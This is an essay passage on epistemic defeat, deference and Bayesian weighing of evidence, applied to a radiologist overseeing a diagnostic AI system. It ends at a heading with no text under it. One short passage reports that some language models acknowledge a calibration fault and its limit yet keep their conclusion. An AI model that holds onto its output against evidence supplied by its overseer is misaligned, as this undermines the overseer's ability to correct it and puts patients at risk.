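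Harman also described a woman, Jill, who reads a true newspaper report of a political leader's assassination and misses a false denial on national television. He thought that she doesn't know of the assassination. Some philosophers say this is because so many people in her society have heard the denial. If so, a false rumour about a scanner could stop a radiologist from knowing what its images show if it spread through the whole department, but not if only one technician believed it. This makes knowledge depend heavily on gossip, so closeness seems the better explanation of why the letters matter.

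How close evidence is doesn't settle whether someone *should* have looked at it. Graf (2025), in *The No Defeater Clause*, separates availability from responsibility with another unopened letter, this one about a friend's whereabouts. If the letter is on my own desk, it may be both available to me and something I ought to have read. If it is on a colleague's desk, it may be available without being my responsibility, and if it is at the post office, it is neither. Evidence that someone lacks but should have had is one kind of normative defeater. Many epistemologists now think it can take away justification as well as knowledge.

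Sanford Goldberg's reason, as Graf reports it, is that people are entitled to expect certain things of one another as inquirers. A patient can expect a radiologist to have read the notices about her scanner, whether or not the radiologist has any doubt about it. On Goldberg's view, the radiologist is strictly liable for the evidence she should have had, so its effect on her justification doesn't depend on whether she was careless. Simion, a philosopher at Glasgow, criticises this kind of ignorance on different grounds, treating resistance to easily available evidence as a malfunction in how a person forms beliefs.

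Hilary Kornblith describes a stubborn young physicist who presents his pet hypothesis at a conference and pays so little attention to critics that he doesn't hear a colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief is now unjustified, because his ignorance is his own fault. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, who hold that justification depends only on the evidence a person has, reply that his failing is moral or professional. Graf answers that it is also epistemic, since a physicist who doesn't listen has less evidence and forms beliefs less reliably. Graf seems right that such habits make a person a worse inquirer, but Conee and Feldman could accept that and still call this belief a reasonable response to the evidence the physicist has. A hospital can require its radiologists to read the log without settling this dispute.

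One might hope to include unseen evidence simply by asking whether all the available evidence, seen and unseen, supports the belief. Graf rejects this with two cases:

- Sarah believes something she read in an unreliable tabloid, whose reputation she could and should have checked. By luck, the columnist she read is exceptionally reliable.
- Michael believes that the tip of the tongue is mainly responsible for tasting sweetness. He learned it at school and has checked it in his old biology book, but a quick web search would have told him that it is a well-known mistake.

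The total evidence supports Sarah's belief and counts against Michael's, yet Graf thinks only Michael's is justified. This suggests a responsibilist rule, on which a belief is undefeated if and only if the person is epistemically responsible in holding it. Graf explains responsibility in terms of higher-order evidence. The person must have evidence that the total relevant evidence, including whatever she hasn't seen, supports her belief on balance, and she must properly base the belief on it. A doctor who diagnoses from a blood test should know something about how reliable such tests are and about his own record in reading them. If he doesn't, we can blame him even when the diagnosis is correct. Graf adds that the doctor needn't consciously think about any of this while reading the result.

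Suppose a radiologist knows that the scanner is tested daily and that the hospital normally warns her of faults. One morning a fault distorts an image, and the warning fails to reach her. By this rule, her belief that the image shows cancer may still be undefeated. That is a fair way to judge her but a less natural way to judge her report, because her care doesn't make the distorted image better evidence of cancer. To decide whether to trust the report, the hospital should ask about the scanner as well as about her.

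### When someone has the evidence but does not see its bearing

Michael Bergmann gives an example in which a fact that someone already knows later becomes a defeater. I believe that my cousin Maggie is at her boyfriend's house, because he told me she would be. My younger brother tells me that the family is hiding this from her father, and that when my sister announces that Maggie is in the basement, it will be code for "at her boyfriend's". My sister makes the announcement, and I keep my belief. Then my older brother, who is very reliable, tells me that the code was a joke. I already knew what my sister had said, but her words now count against my belief.

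A radiologist could likewise read in the log that the scanner's error was 4 per cent and see no problem until a physicist mentions that anything above 2 per cent distorts outlines. We should criticise her for the delay only if she should have known the limit. If she had good reason to think the limit was 5 per cent, she was no more careless than I was about the code.

Sometimes evidence clearly bears on a person's belief, but she refuses to accept it. In Jennifer Lackey's example, an optometrist tells Alice that her vision is almost completely unreliable. He is usually reliable but is wrong this time, and she rejects the diagnosis for no good reason. As she leaves, she sees a car accident and believes that it happened. Lackey thinks Alice has a normative defeater, but in a different sense from the case of the unread letter, since Alice already has the evidence. As Graham and Lyons set out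 Lackey's definition, a claim *q* is a normative defeater for someone's belief when her evidence justifies believing *q*, *q* would count against her belief if she accepted it, and she *ought* to believe *q*. Here *q* is the claim that Alice's vision is unreliable.

Graham and Lyons agree that Alice's belief in the accident is unjustified, but they think the optometrist's word is enough to defeat it, whether or not she ought to believe what he said. Their counterexample works like Pollock's case of Smith and Jones. Edwina telephones David to say that it is raining, and Fiona, whom he has equal reason to trust, telephones to say that it isn't. If David ignores Fiona, his belief that it is raining is unjustified. Lackey's account could explain this only if he ought to believe that it is *not* raining, but he ought to believe neither claim. Their objection to Lackey seems decisive for cases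 like David's, and it makes an objector's task easier. The technician only has to give the radiologist evidence that leaves the image's worth in doubt, without convincing her that it is worthless.

On Bergmann's own account, a person has a defeater for a belief if and only if she consciously takes the belief to be defeated. That is, she thinks she has good reasons either to deny it or to distrust its grounds. The reasons needn't actually be good. Evidence that she hasn't connected to the belief doesn't defeat it.

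Bergmann supports the last point with the case of Chuck, who has a disorder that makes him think anything he hears between 4:15 and 4:30 p.m. is unreliable. At 4:20 his alarm wakes him from a nap. Workmen in his front yard tell him they are repairing his water line, and he believes them. If he thought about the time, he would distrust them. Bergmann thinks Chuck still knows what they are doing.

Most people would probably agree, but perhaps only because the doubt Chuck has overlooked is silly. Graf's example of Carl is harder. Carl saw his colleague Hao on campus and says that she is in town. He could easily recall another colleague telling him that Hao was about to leave on holiday, which would make him suspect that he had seen her twin sister. He also has a memory of Hao telling him that she would stay all summer, but it would take him a long time to recall it. His total evidence supports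 his belief, and he doesn't take the belief to be defeated, so on Bergmann's account he has no defeater. Graf thinks that the belief is unjustified because only luck saved it. A radiologist who forgets a scanner warning that she could recall at once is more like Carl than Chuck.

### Whether the objection must itself be justified

If taking a belief to be defeated is enough to defeat it, a groundless objection can succeed. Alvin Plantinga accepts this consequence. Suppose someone believes he is made of flesh and bone, and then a cognitive disorder convinces him that his head is made of blown glass. Plantinga holds that he now has a defeater for his original belief. Although the disorder was a malfunction, it would be a further failure of rationality for him to keep believing his head is flesh while he believes it is glass.

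In Plantinga's other, less peculiar example, your uncle tells me that you were born in Yankton, South Dakota. You then tell me that you were born in New Haven, and explain how your uncle got it wrong. I should stop believing that you were born in Yankton. In fact your parents lied to you, so by Plantinga's standards neither your belief that you were born in New Haven nor mine has the warrant that knowledge requires. This shows that a sincere and reasonable objection can defeat a conclusion even when the objection is wrong. It doesn't show that an irrational objection can, because I had good reason to believe you.

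William Alston replied that a belief must have some positive standing to defeat another belief that has it, and must also have *more* warrant than the belief it defeats. The first requirement is plausible, but the second seems too strong, since Fiona's call was no stronger evidence than Edwina's and still left David without a justified belief about the rain.

Bergmann accepts Alston's argument as an account of how people should revise their beliefs. When two beliefs conflict, they should give up the less reasonable one. But he denies that this shows which beliefs are justified before they do so. Someone who believes, however irrationally, that she is a brain in a vat should give up that belief rather than her belief that she has hands. Until she does, Bergmann says, she isn't justified in believing that she has hands.

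Graham and Lyons think this gives the irrational belief too much power. Holding two conflicting beliefs is a reason to change something, but the well-supported belief may not be the one at fault. They compare this to the case of someone who irrationally believes that a tank of piranhas is a hologram. Even if he ought, given that belief, to be willing to put his hand in the tank, it doesn't follow that doing so would be rational, because the belief itself is irrational.

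Suppose a radiologist becomes convinced, for no reason, that the scanner fails on Fridays. On Plantinga's and Bergmann's accounts, she can't justifiably accept a Friday report while she believes this. On Graham and Lyons's account, her evidence still supports accepting it, and she should give up the superstition. Either way, her conviction gives her colleagues no reason to distrust the scan. The hospital could sensibly give her Friday scans to someone else, because a doctor who thinks an image is worthless is unlikely to read it well, but it shouldn't record her belief as a defeater for the system's reports.

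### When someone sees the point and does not revise

A defeater keeps its force even if the person goes on holding the belief it defeats. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Kurtis, who believes his wife's denial of an affair. He then sees her in a romantic embrace with a neighbour, but rationalises what he saw and still believes she is honest. What he saw makes his belief unjustified from then on, unless something cancels it.

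Kurtis's belief appears to be false, but Lasonen Aarnio (2010), in *Unreasonable knowledge*, considers people who ignore strong evidence against a true belief. Suzy sees a red object in normal light and knows that it is red. A trustworthy authority then tells her, wrongly, that a trick light would make it look red whatever its colour, and she ignores him. Most philosophers think that she no longer knows the object is red, but Lasonen Aarnio argues that she may still know it.

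Her argument starts from a simple theory on which knowledge is belief that is safe from error. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have held a relevantly similar belief that was false. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief that is not safe. Suzy's belief was safe before the warning, because the light was normal and she could not easily have misjudged the colour. It is just as safe after the warning if she keeps it on the same basis and her stubbornness could not easily have led her to believe that the object was some other colour.

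One could reply that Suzy is now using a bad method, because she trusts her eyes despite good evidence that they mislead her. Lasonen Aarnio answers that a method that usually fails can be safe in the circumstances in which someone uses it, and gives the example of a barometer that is accurate only at low air pressure. Someone who works only at high altitude, where the pressure could not easily be anything but low, can use it to form perfectly safe beliefs.

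Lasonen Aarnio agrees that Suzy has done something wrong, because reasonable people manage their beliefs by policies that tend to produce knowledge in normal cases, and ignoring trustworthy warnings is a terrible policy. Lasonen Aarnio thinks people deny that Suzy knows because they mistake being unreasonable for lacking knowledge.

She rejects the simpler explanation that the warning makes it look as though Suzy could be right only by luck. In one example, Fred puts one red ball and one black ball in a bag, then draws a ball 10,000 times, putting it back each time. He gets red every time, which has a chance of 1 in 2 to the power of 10,000. The draws are no reason to think that a trick of the light made him misperceive the balls, yet people also deny that he still knows there is a black ball in the bag. Fred's case is like Suzy's in that both would be unreasonable to stick to their beliefs.

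Smithies, in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, replies with a variant of the case of Andy, the pilot who receives a warning about oxygen. His pilot's sums are also right, but the warning is false and he ignores it. Smithies has three objections to saying that the pilot still knows he has enough fuel:

1. It conflicts with the strong intuition that the pilot doesn't know, and Smithies would explain an intuition away only as a last resort.
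2. Knowledge requires a reliable disposition as well as a safe belief. Someone who believes Fermat's Last Theorem through wishful thinking can't be wrong, because the theorem is necessarily true, but she doesn't know it.
3. If the pilot knows he has enough fuel, it should be permissible for him to act on it. Yet his family could justly be angry that he did.

Defenders of Lasonen Aarnio could accept the third objection's premise about anger and reply that the family are angry at his recklessness, which she also condemns. The Fermat example is harder to answer, and it counts against any theory that requires only safety.

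Smithies thinks the stubborn pilot never knew, so the warning, which changes neither his evidence about the fuel nor the way he holds his belief, doesn't destroy any knowledge. In Smithies's view, a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would respond properly to changes in what the evidence supports, and this pilot would ignore a co-pilot who pointed out a real mistake in his arithmetic. A more open-minded pilot did know, and loses his knowledge when the warning leads him to give up his belief.

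We trust a diagnosis less if the doctor would have ignored every sign that it was wrong, even when no such sign appeared. In the same way, whether a pilot knows something before take-off could depend on how he would treat a warning he hasn't received, odd as that sounds. On either view, the pilot should stop relying on his calculation until he can check it.

### The system, the overseer and the reviewer

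A scanner fault breaks the link between ragged edges and cancer whether or not the system reading the scan can detect the fault. Many such systems take an image and return a score. A system not built to receive calibration data can't take account of the fault, so it will go on giving the same score to the same image. If a defeater counted only when the system accepted it, nothing the technician found could defeat this system's reports, and systems would be harder to criticise the less information they could receive, which can't be right.

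A conversational system could at least answer "I stand by my report." That answer alone doesn't make the report more reliable, just as Alice's refusal doesn't make her eyesight more reliable. The scanner fault still undercuts the overseer's inference from the report, because that inference doesn't use the system's agreement as a premise. But if the system gives a reason for standing by the report, such as a test pattern in the image that came out correctly, it has offered a possible defeater-defeater, a consideration that would cancel the objection, and the overseer should check it.

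The overseer may also have good grounds to suspend judgement before anyone can name a fault. The pilot in Smithies's example shouldn't rely on his arithmetic, even though he can't point to a mistake in it and there isn't one. Suppose the system normally reports malignancy in one scan out of twenty, and this morning it has done so in nine out of twenty. If the scans are independent and the usual rate still applies, the chance of nine or more is about one in five million. Either these patients are unusual or something has gone wrong with the scanner or the system. If the radiologist checks the appointment list and finds an ordinary mix of patients, she has good reason to stop relying on the morning's reports, including this one, though she can't say what has gone wrong.

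A bare feeling that something is off is weaker. Bergmann would let it defeat her belief if she thought it was a good reason for doubt. Graham and Lyons would ask whether it is evidence, which depends on whether such feelings have accompanied real errors in the past. An experienced radiologist's feelings might have, and the hospital could find out by recording them before anyone knows the results. In neither case should she conclude that the nodule is benign.

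Six months later, a reviewer opens the file and finds the log entry. If the patient is still waiting for surgery because of that scan, the entry defeats the report for everyone who now learns of it, even if it was reasonable for the radiologist to accept the report. If the reviewer is judging the radiologist, he has to ask what she had read and what she should have read. If the entry turns out to belong to another machine, a radiologist who had read it and suspended judgement would still have been right to do so, because she could not have known then that it was misleading.

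The reviewer should also find out why she didn't act on the fault, because each cause needs a different remedy. If she never saw the entry, the hospital can send faults straight to her screen. If she saw "4 per cent" and didn't know what it meant, the hospital can print the limit beside the reading. If she understood the reading and signed the report anyway, more information won't help, and the next such scan needs a second reader.

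An overseer can diagnose a conversational system's refusal in the same way, by giving it the reading, then the limit, and checking whether its answer changes. Experimenters have found that some language models acknowledge both facts and still keep their conclusion. When this happens, the overseer has no further fact to supply, and she can act on the fault without the system's agreement.

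## Weighing the objection against the system's reliability

An overseer who knows that a scanner was faulty can stop relying on its image. More often, the system has a good record, and she must decide whether an objection is strong enough to outweigh it. Probability theory lets her compare the two if she can roughly estimate how often each source is right.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds on malignancy are the probability that the nodule is malignant divided by the probability that it is benign, so odds of 3 to 1 mean a 3/4 probability of malignancy. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that evidence if the nodule is malignant divided by the probability of getting it if the nodule is benign. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the evidence are the odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

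Suppose half of all nodules like this one are malignant, so the prior odds are even. The system is right 95% of the time on both malignant and benign nodules. It therefore reports "malignant" for 95% of malignant nodules and 5% of benign ones, so a "malignant" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19. This report raises the odds of malignancy to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

The radiologist is right 80% of the time, and she reads the nodule as benign. She says this of 20% of malignant nodules and 80% of benign ones, so her reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.80 = 1/4 for malignancy. If her mistakes are independent of the system's, her objection lowers the odds of malignancy to 4.75 to 1, a probability of 83%. Malignancy is still much more likely than a benign nodule.

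A negative biopsy is stronger evidence. If biopsies come back negative for 10% of malignant nodules, because the needle sometimes misses, and for 98% of benign ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.10/0.98, or roughly 1/10. Combining the biopsy with the report alone leaves the odds of malignancy at 1.94 to 1, or 66%. The odds fall below even only when her reading is included too, which brings them to 0.48 to 1, or 33%.

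Undercutting defeaters change the report's likelihood ratio instead of adding a new one. Suppose the scanner was certainly miscalibrated, so badly that the system would report malignancy as often for benign nodules as for malignant ones. The report's ratio is then 1, and the odds of cancer return to even. The fault probably spoils the radiologist's reading too, since she used the same image. But the biopsy is still as informative as before. A negative result, which left a 66% chance of cancer when the report was sound, now leaves a 9% chance.

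The audit works the same way. If it shows that the system is right only 60% of the time on this hospital's scans, the report's ratio drops to 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and the probability of malignancy drops to 60%. If the image is sound, the radiologist's reading is now better evidence than the report, and adding it lowers the probability to 27%.

An overseer may also be unsure whether there was a fault at all, in which case her doubt partly defeats the report. If she thinks a fault is 50% likely, and a faulty scanner would make the system report malignancy half the time whatever the truth, the probability of malignancy is 72.5%, halfway between 95% and 50%.

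### When few nodules are malignant

The report made malignancy 95% likely, which matches how often the system is right only because the prior odds were even. In a screening programme where 5% of nodules are malignant, the prior odds are 1 to 19. The same report multiplies those odds by 19, which makes malignancy 50% likely. Among 2,000 such nodules, 100 are malignant, and the system reports 95 of them as malignant. It also reports 5% of the 1,900 benign ones as malignant, which is another 95, so half its alarms are false even though it is as accurate as before.

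Here are the probabilities of malignancy for both settings:

| Evidence | Half of nodules malignant | 5% of nodules malignant |
|---|---|---|
| System's report alone | 95% | 50% |
| Report and the radiologist's contrary reading | 83% | 20% |
| Report and a negative biopsy | 66% | 9% |
| Report, contrary reading and negative biopsy | 33% | 2% |
| Report from a system found 60% accurate | 60% | 7% |
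| Report from a uselessly miscalibrated scan | 50% | 5% |

Most nodules in the screening programme are benign, so an overseer who says "I read it as benign", even without giving reasons, provides enough evidence to make cancer unlikely. An overseer who relies on the system's accuracy and ignores how common the condition is will reject too few of the system's alarms.

The last row is easy to get wrong. Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* gives the general formula for an instrument that is equally reliable on both kinds of case. If *p* is the prior probability and *r* the reliability, the probability after a positive reading is *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]. When *r* is 0.5, this equals *p*. So learning that an instrument does no better than chance returns the user to her prior probability, which is 5% for the screening programme. A radiologist who discards a worthless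 report and concludes that the probability is now 50% is ignoring what she knew before the scan.

### When the overseer and the system make the same mistakes

The radiologist and the system use the same image, and the system may have been trained on labels that radiologists wrote, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

In 100 scans with even prior odds, the system is wrong on 5 and the radiologist on 20. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong on 1. They disagree on 23, and the system is right on 19 of those and the radiologist on 4, so the odds are 4.75 to 1 in the system's favor when they disagree.

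Now suppose that she makes half of the system's mistakes as well as her own, so that both are wrong on 2.5 scans in every 100. She is then right and the system wrong on only 2.5 scans, while the system is right and she is wrong on 17.5. The odds that the system is right when they disagree rise to 7 to 1, or 87.5%. If she shares five in every six of the system's mistakes, the odds are 19 to 1, the same as if she had never looked.

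Shared mistakes also make agreement less reassuring. When she and the system both say "malignant", the odds that they are right are 76 to 1 if their mistakes are independent, but only 31 to 1 if she shares half of the system's mistakes.

With these error rates and even prior odds, the overseer's contrary reading alone cannot bring the probability of cancer below 80%, whatever the pattern of mistakes. Her objection is strongest if she never makes a mistake on a scan that the system gets wrong. Even then, she is right in 5 disagreements and wrong in 20, so the odds of cancer are still 4 to 1.

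The overseer needs evidence that the overall rates leave out, such as a feature of the image that others can check or a record on scans of this kind. If she is right about 95% of nodules near the chest wall and the system is right about only 70%, her "benign" outweighs its "malignant" there and leaves an 11% chance of cancer, again assuming that their errors are independent.

### Why defeat troubles Bayesians

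Bayesians hold that a rational person's degrees of confidence behave like probabilities and change by conditionalisation, which means that after she learns E, her confidence in a hypothesis should equal her earlier confidence in it given E. It was easy to account for a scanner fault in the calculations above because the overseer learned that the system had reported malignancy, and she could say how likely such a report was with and without a fault.

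Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2009 that things go wrong when someone learns by looking. Suppose the radiologist looks at the image and her confidence in malignancy goes from 50% to 90%. She hasn't learned a statement about the image that she could conditionalise on. The standard rule for such cases, Jeffrey conditionalisation, changes the probability of malignancy and leaves alone how likely everything else is given malignancy or given its absence. The trouble then comes in three steps:

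1. Before she looks, she thinks there is a 10% chance of a scanner fault, whether the nodule is malignant or benign.
2. Looking changes her confidence in malignancy, but the rule leaves both of those 10% figures as they were.
3. So a fault is still equally likely either way, and when she learns of one, she has no reason to change her mind about the nodule. She stays at 90%.

That answer is plainly wrong, and it results from a property philosophers call rigidity. As Miller explains, if two propositions are independent, updating on one can't make the other count against it.

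Several Bayesians have replied that the rule is fine and Weisberg misapplied it. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that Weisberg used the wrong partition (the list of possibilities among which the experience redistributes confidence). For the scan, a better list would cover whether the scanner works as well as whether the nodule is malignant. Before looking, she gives 45% each to "malignant, scanner working" and "benign, scanner working", and 5% each to "malignant, scanner faulty" and "benign, scanner faulty". Suppose a working scanner shows ragged edges on 95% of malignant nodules and 5% of benign ones, and a faulty scanner shows them on half of each. Once she sees a ragged edge, the four figures become 85.5%, 4.5%, 5% and 5%. She is now a little over 90% confident of malignancy, and if she learns that the scanner is faulty, her confidence falls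 back to 50%, as it should.

Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also rejects the charge, including Weisberg's later extension of it to two rival theories of uncertain belief. Miller answers that conditionalisation is only part of the Bayesian account of learning from perception, and the other part needn't preserve independence. But Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence*, accepts that the standard rules are inadequate and proposes a new one for evidence whose bearing depends on the person's background theory. An overseer can mostly avoid the problem by recording what she saw ("ragged edge") separately from what she concluded ("malignant"), so that she can stop inferring one from the other if a fault later comes to light.

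Higher-order defeat is harder to overcome. In Schoenfield's version of the oxygen-warning case, the pilot starts out thinking it 50% likely that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. Her dials strongly indicate that she does, and she reasons correctly from them and becomes confident. She then gets the false warning about oxygen, which adds that pilots short of oxygen do no better than chance at such reasoning. It seems that her confidence should go back to about 50%.

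Conditionalisation doesn't give this result. Before take-off, an ideal Bayesian has already worked out how likely the plane is to reach Los Angeles given any set of dial readings, and these readings make it very likely. She also thinks the state of her brain doesn't affect how far the fuel will go, so the probability of arriving is as high given the readings *and* the warning as it is given the readings alone. If she conditionalises, she ignores ground control. While she is still on the ground, she should even expect a plan to ignore such a warning to make her beliefs most accurate.

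Schoenfield shows that the obvious remedy, treating her own reasoning as an instrument like a thermometer, undermines itself. On this approach, she starts out 50% confident that the readings support a yes, becomes more confident when her reasoning concludes that they do, and goes back to 50% when she learns that her reasoning is no better than chance. But if she is undecided about which answer the readings support, she should be undecided about Los Angeles when she has only the readings. The readings by themselves then don't support a yes, and once she realises this, she can no longer make the judgement that was meant to serve as the instrument's output.

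Schoenfield suggests that the pilot is uncertain about what she would think after careful reflection, not about what is rational. When she forms a snap opinion, she defers to her considered opinion as she would to an expert's, and the warning removes her grounds for doing so. This seems a fair description of what people do, though Schoenfield doesn't offer it as a theory of ideal rationality.

The radiologist can assess the system's record from outside when she doubts it, but judging her own reliability is harder when she doubts herself at the end of a night shift. A colleague who knows how often tired radiologists are wrong is better placed to estimate how likely she is to be mistaken.

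### Adding the system's verdict or giving way to it

So far the radiologist's reading has counted for something, however small. Some philosophers think she should drop it when the other source is much more reliable. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief is "a reason for me to believe p that replaces my other reasons". Jäger (2022) surveys the dispute over this preemption view in *Epistemic Authority*. On the rival total evidence view, the radiologist should give the authority's verdict great weight but add it to the reasons she already has.

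The choice of view can decide the case. Given even prior odds, a report of malignancy, a contrary reading of the image and a negative biopsy, the total evidence view puts the probability of malignancy at 33%. Preemption as Zagzebski words it excludes both the reading and the biopsy, which leaves 95%. Later versions of preemption keep any evidence that the authority hasn't considered, so they count the biopsy but not the reading, and the probability is 66%.

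The main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski takes from Joseph Raz, appeals to track records. Someone who always adopts the authority's judgement makes mistakes only as often as the authority does. On 100 scans, the radiologist makes 20 mistakes by herself and 5 if she always goes along with the system. If she overrules it in half of their 23 disagreements, picked at random, she makes 12.5 on average. Any such compromise does worse than complete deference unless she can tell when to overrule the system. Experiments are needed to find out how often people can do this.

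This is a good argument against overruling the system over a mere difference of opinion. But the total evidence view also keeps the system's conclusion, since it still puts the probability of malignancy at 83%. It only recommends being less confident, and the track record supports that. If her mistakes are independent, the system is right in 19 of the 23 cases where she disagrees and in 76 of the 77 where she agrees. Someone who says "95%" every time ignores a difference that would be very useful in choosing which patients to test again. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, likewise argue that the principle is false under reasonable assumptions about reliability.

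Jäger also objects that the authority may have missed something. The philosopher Józef Bocheński, as a trainee pilot, carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor said "Nonsense!", told him to fly at 5,500 feet on another route, and climbed into the plane without giving a reason. Bocheński had reasons for his plan, and nothing suggested that the instructor had considered them. Jäger also doubts that anyone improves her position by ceasing to base a belief on good reasons. Jennifer Lackey adds that people raised among fanatics will choose fanatics as their authorities, and under preemption they may not then use what they know. Jäger answers that a fanatic isn't in a better position to know and so isn't an authority in the relevant sense, but this is little help to someone who believes the fanatic is one.

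In *Epistemic Authority: Preemption Through Undercutting Defeat*, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann try to rescue preemption by deriving it from ordinary defeat. They rely on what they call source-sensitive defeaters, which count against trusting a particular source of a belief, in this case the layperson's own assessment of the evidence. They argue that when the layperson learns what an authority believes, she gains reason to think that the belief results from a better evaluation of her evidence than her own, and that this completely undercuts her evaluation.

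Hexsel explains the argument in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*. If a person gives some weight to evidence that the authority has already considered, her confidence will differ at least slightly from the authority's. But she has reason to think the authority's confidence is more accurate, so it would be irrational for her to choose a different one. Lackey replies that the person could give the evidence some weight and still end up with the same confidence as the authority. Hexsel finds it hard to see how evidence could have weight and make no difference.

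This version answers Bocheński's complaint because it has limits. Grundmann says in *Preemptive Authority* that an expert's judgement screens off a layperson's reasons only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence allows more than one rational answer. If Bocheński had grounds to think his instructor hadn't seen the weather forecast, he could go on using it.

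Grundmann argues that a layperson can't reject an expert's verdict merely because it seems absurd, since the expert may have defeated the reasons that make it seem so. In his example, a rope tied tightly round the equator is lengthened by 12 metres. Most people guess that it would still lie almost flat on the ground, but it would hang 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. A layperson may still appeal to logic, to other experts or to another discipline. For example, someone with no training in radiology can reject a system's report of a nodule wider than the patient's chest.

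An overseer has an advantage over someone facing a human expert, because she can often find out exactly what information the system used. If its only input is the image, its conclusion doesn't reflect the biopsy, the patient's history or the maintenance log, and even preemptionists should let her use them. The remaining dispute is over whether her own reading of the image should count too.

On that point, Constantin and Grundmann's argument seems to go wrong where it compares the system's confidence with hers. The system is certainly more accurate than she is alone, but that doesn't make it more accurate than the two combined, and it isn't if their mistakes are independent. A preemptionist could accept the calculation and say that it uses the fact that a reader with an 80% record said "benign", rather than reusing the ragged edge as evidence. That reply is reasonable, but it gives the other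 side most of what it wanted, because the overseer's disagreement again counts against the report. Her reading deserves no weight only if it adds no information to the report, as when she shares five in six of the system's mistakes.

### Four reasons to withhold deference

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies the debate to AI systems. He thinks that some qualify as artificial epistemic authorities, meaning that they are reliably in a better position than their users to get the truth about some domain. But he rejects preemption, and argues that the usual objections are stronger for AI. People may assume that a system with impressive statistics has already taken their reasons into account. An opaque system also offers no reasons to replace the ones that its user gives up, and it doesn't hesitate or contradict itself in the ways that make people doubt a human expert. (Many systems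 do give a score, and a score of 0.51 is a sort of hesitation, if somebody has checked that low scores go with more mistakes.)

Lange's alternative is to defer by default, but to withhold or revisit deference under any of four conditions:

- *Domain mismatch*: the question lies outside the domain in which anyone has validated the system.
- *Reliability undermining*: evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
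- *Conflicting authority*: a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- *Novel evidence*: the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Domain mismatch is a sound reason to hesitate. If developers tested a system only on adults, its 95% record is weak evidence of how accurately it reads a child's scan. The likelihood ratio of its report is then unknown, rather than 1 as it was with the ruined scanner, and the overseer should try to find it. But every patient belongs to some group on which nobody has validated the system, such as left-handed accountants, so a mismatch matters only when there is some reason to think it affects accuracy.

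Evidence of recurring errors needs more care, since a system that is wrong 5% of the time already makes recurring errors. If an audit lowers the system's estimated accuracy from 95% to 90%, it is still more accurate than the radiologist, and when it reports cancer and she disagrees, the chance of cancer is still 69%. If a system's errors are mostly false alarms, only its alarms become much weaker evidence. With even prior odds, if a system catches 95% of cancers but also flags 40% of benign nodules, the chance of cancer is 70% after a "malignant" result and 8% after a "benign" one.

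A conflicting authority has the effect Lange wants when the two sources are equally reliable. If a second system, also right 95% of the time and independent of the first, classifies the case as benign, the odds return to even. But three radiologists who are each right 80% of the time aren't comparably reliable to the system, so on a strict reading their disagreement never meets the condition. If all three say "benign" and their mistakes are independent, the odds drop to 19/64 and the chance of cancer to 23%. Doctors with similar training do share mistakes, so the true figure would be higher, but a rule that ignores their disagreement because each is less reliable than the system can't be right.

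The biopsy is novel evidence, and so is the scanner fault if the system had no access to the log. This is perhaps the most useful of the four, because the overseer can check it against a list of the system's inputs. But new evidence can be weak. If something in the patient's history is half as likely with a malignant nodule as with a benign one, it lowers the probability of malignancy only from 95% to about 90%.

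The conditions therefore work better as prompts to recalculate than as automatic grounds for ending deference. Lange's wording, "withholds or revisits", allows for this. He also admits that few current systems meet his standard for an authority, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice when one of the conditions holds. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come close.

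Lange hopes that looking out for the four conditions will keep human experts in practice. If it didn't, and years of deferring to the system reduced the radiologist's accuracy from 80% to 60%, her "benign" would leave the chance of cancer at 93% instead of 83%, so there would be little point in asking her.

### Disagreement between equals, and a second opinion

When neither source is clearly better, the conciliatory camp thinks a reader should become less confident in her conclusion, and the steadfast camp disagrees. According to Moretti and Piazza, the camps disagree in the same way about whether she should become less confident that the evidence supports it.

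If two radiologists who are each right 80% of the time disagree about a scan, their likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel, and the odds are what they were before anyone looked. This is the conciliatory answer, and a hospital administrator who knows only their track records would find it hard to dispute. The steadfast view is more plausible for the radiologist who read the scan correctly, because she has the image as well as the records, but the other radiologist also thinks he read it correctly. In *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement*, Grundmann rejects both the total evidence view and the view that peers deserve equal weight, and extends preemption to disagreements of this kind.

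Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose a more practical approach, which Lange cites as similar in spirit to his own. They would resolve disagreements between a doctor and a diagnostic system by bringing in a second human opinion.

How much a second opinion resolves depends on how common the disease is. With even prior odds, the first disagreement leaves an 83% chance of cancer. If a second radiologist, also right 80% of the time and independent of the first, says "malignant", the chance returns to 95%. If she says "benign", it falls only to 54%, so cancer is still more likely than not even though two doctors disagree with the system, and few people would send the patient home. In the screening programme, the first disagreement leaves a 20% chance, and the second opinion raises it to 50% or lowers it to 6%, which separates patients who need a biopsy from those who probably don't.

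The second reader should see the scan before she hears either verdict, since an opinion influenced by the first doctor's adds very little. The hospital also has to be able to afford her, because with these error rates the doctor and the system disagree on 23 scans in every 100, whatever the prevalence.

The proposal does not address scans where the doctor and the system agree. In the screening programme, even if their mistakes are independent, one in five of the nodules that both call malignant is benign, so a surgeon would still want a biopsy when nobody had objected.

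## How well people judge when to override

Overruling a system that is more accurate than the overseer helps only if the overseer can tell which of its outputs are wrong. The American psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic case of someone who can.

### The man with the broken leg

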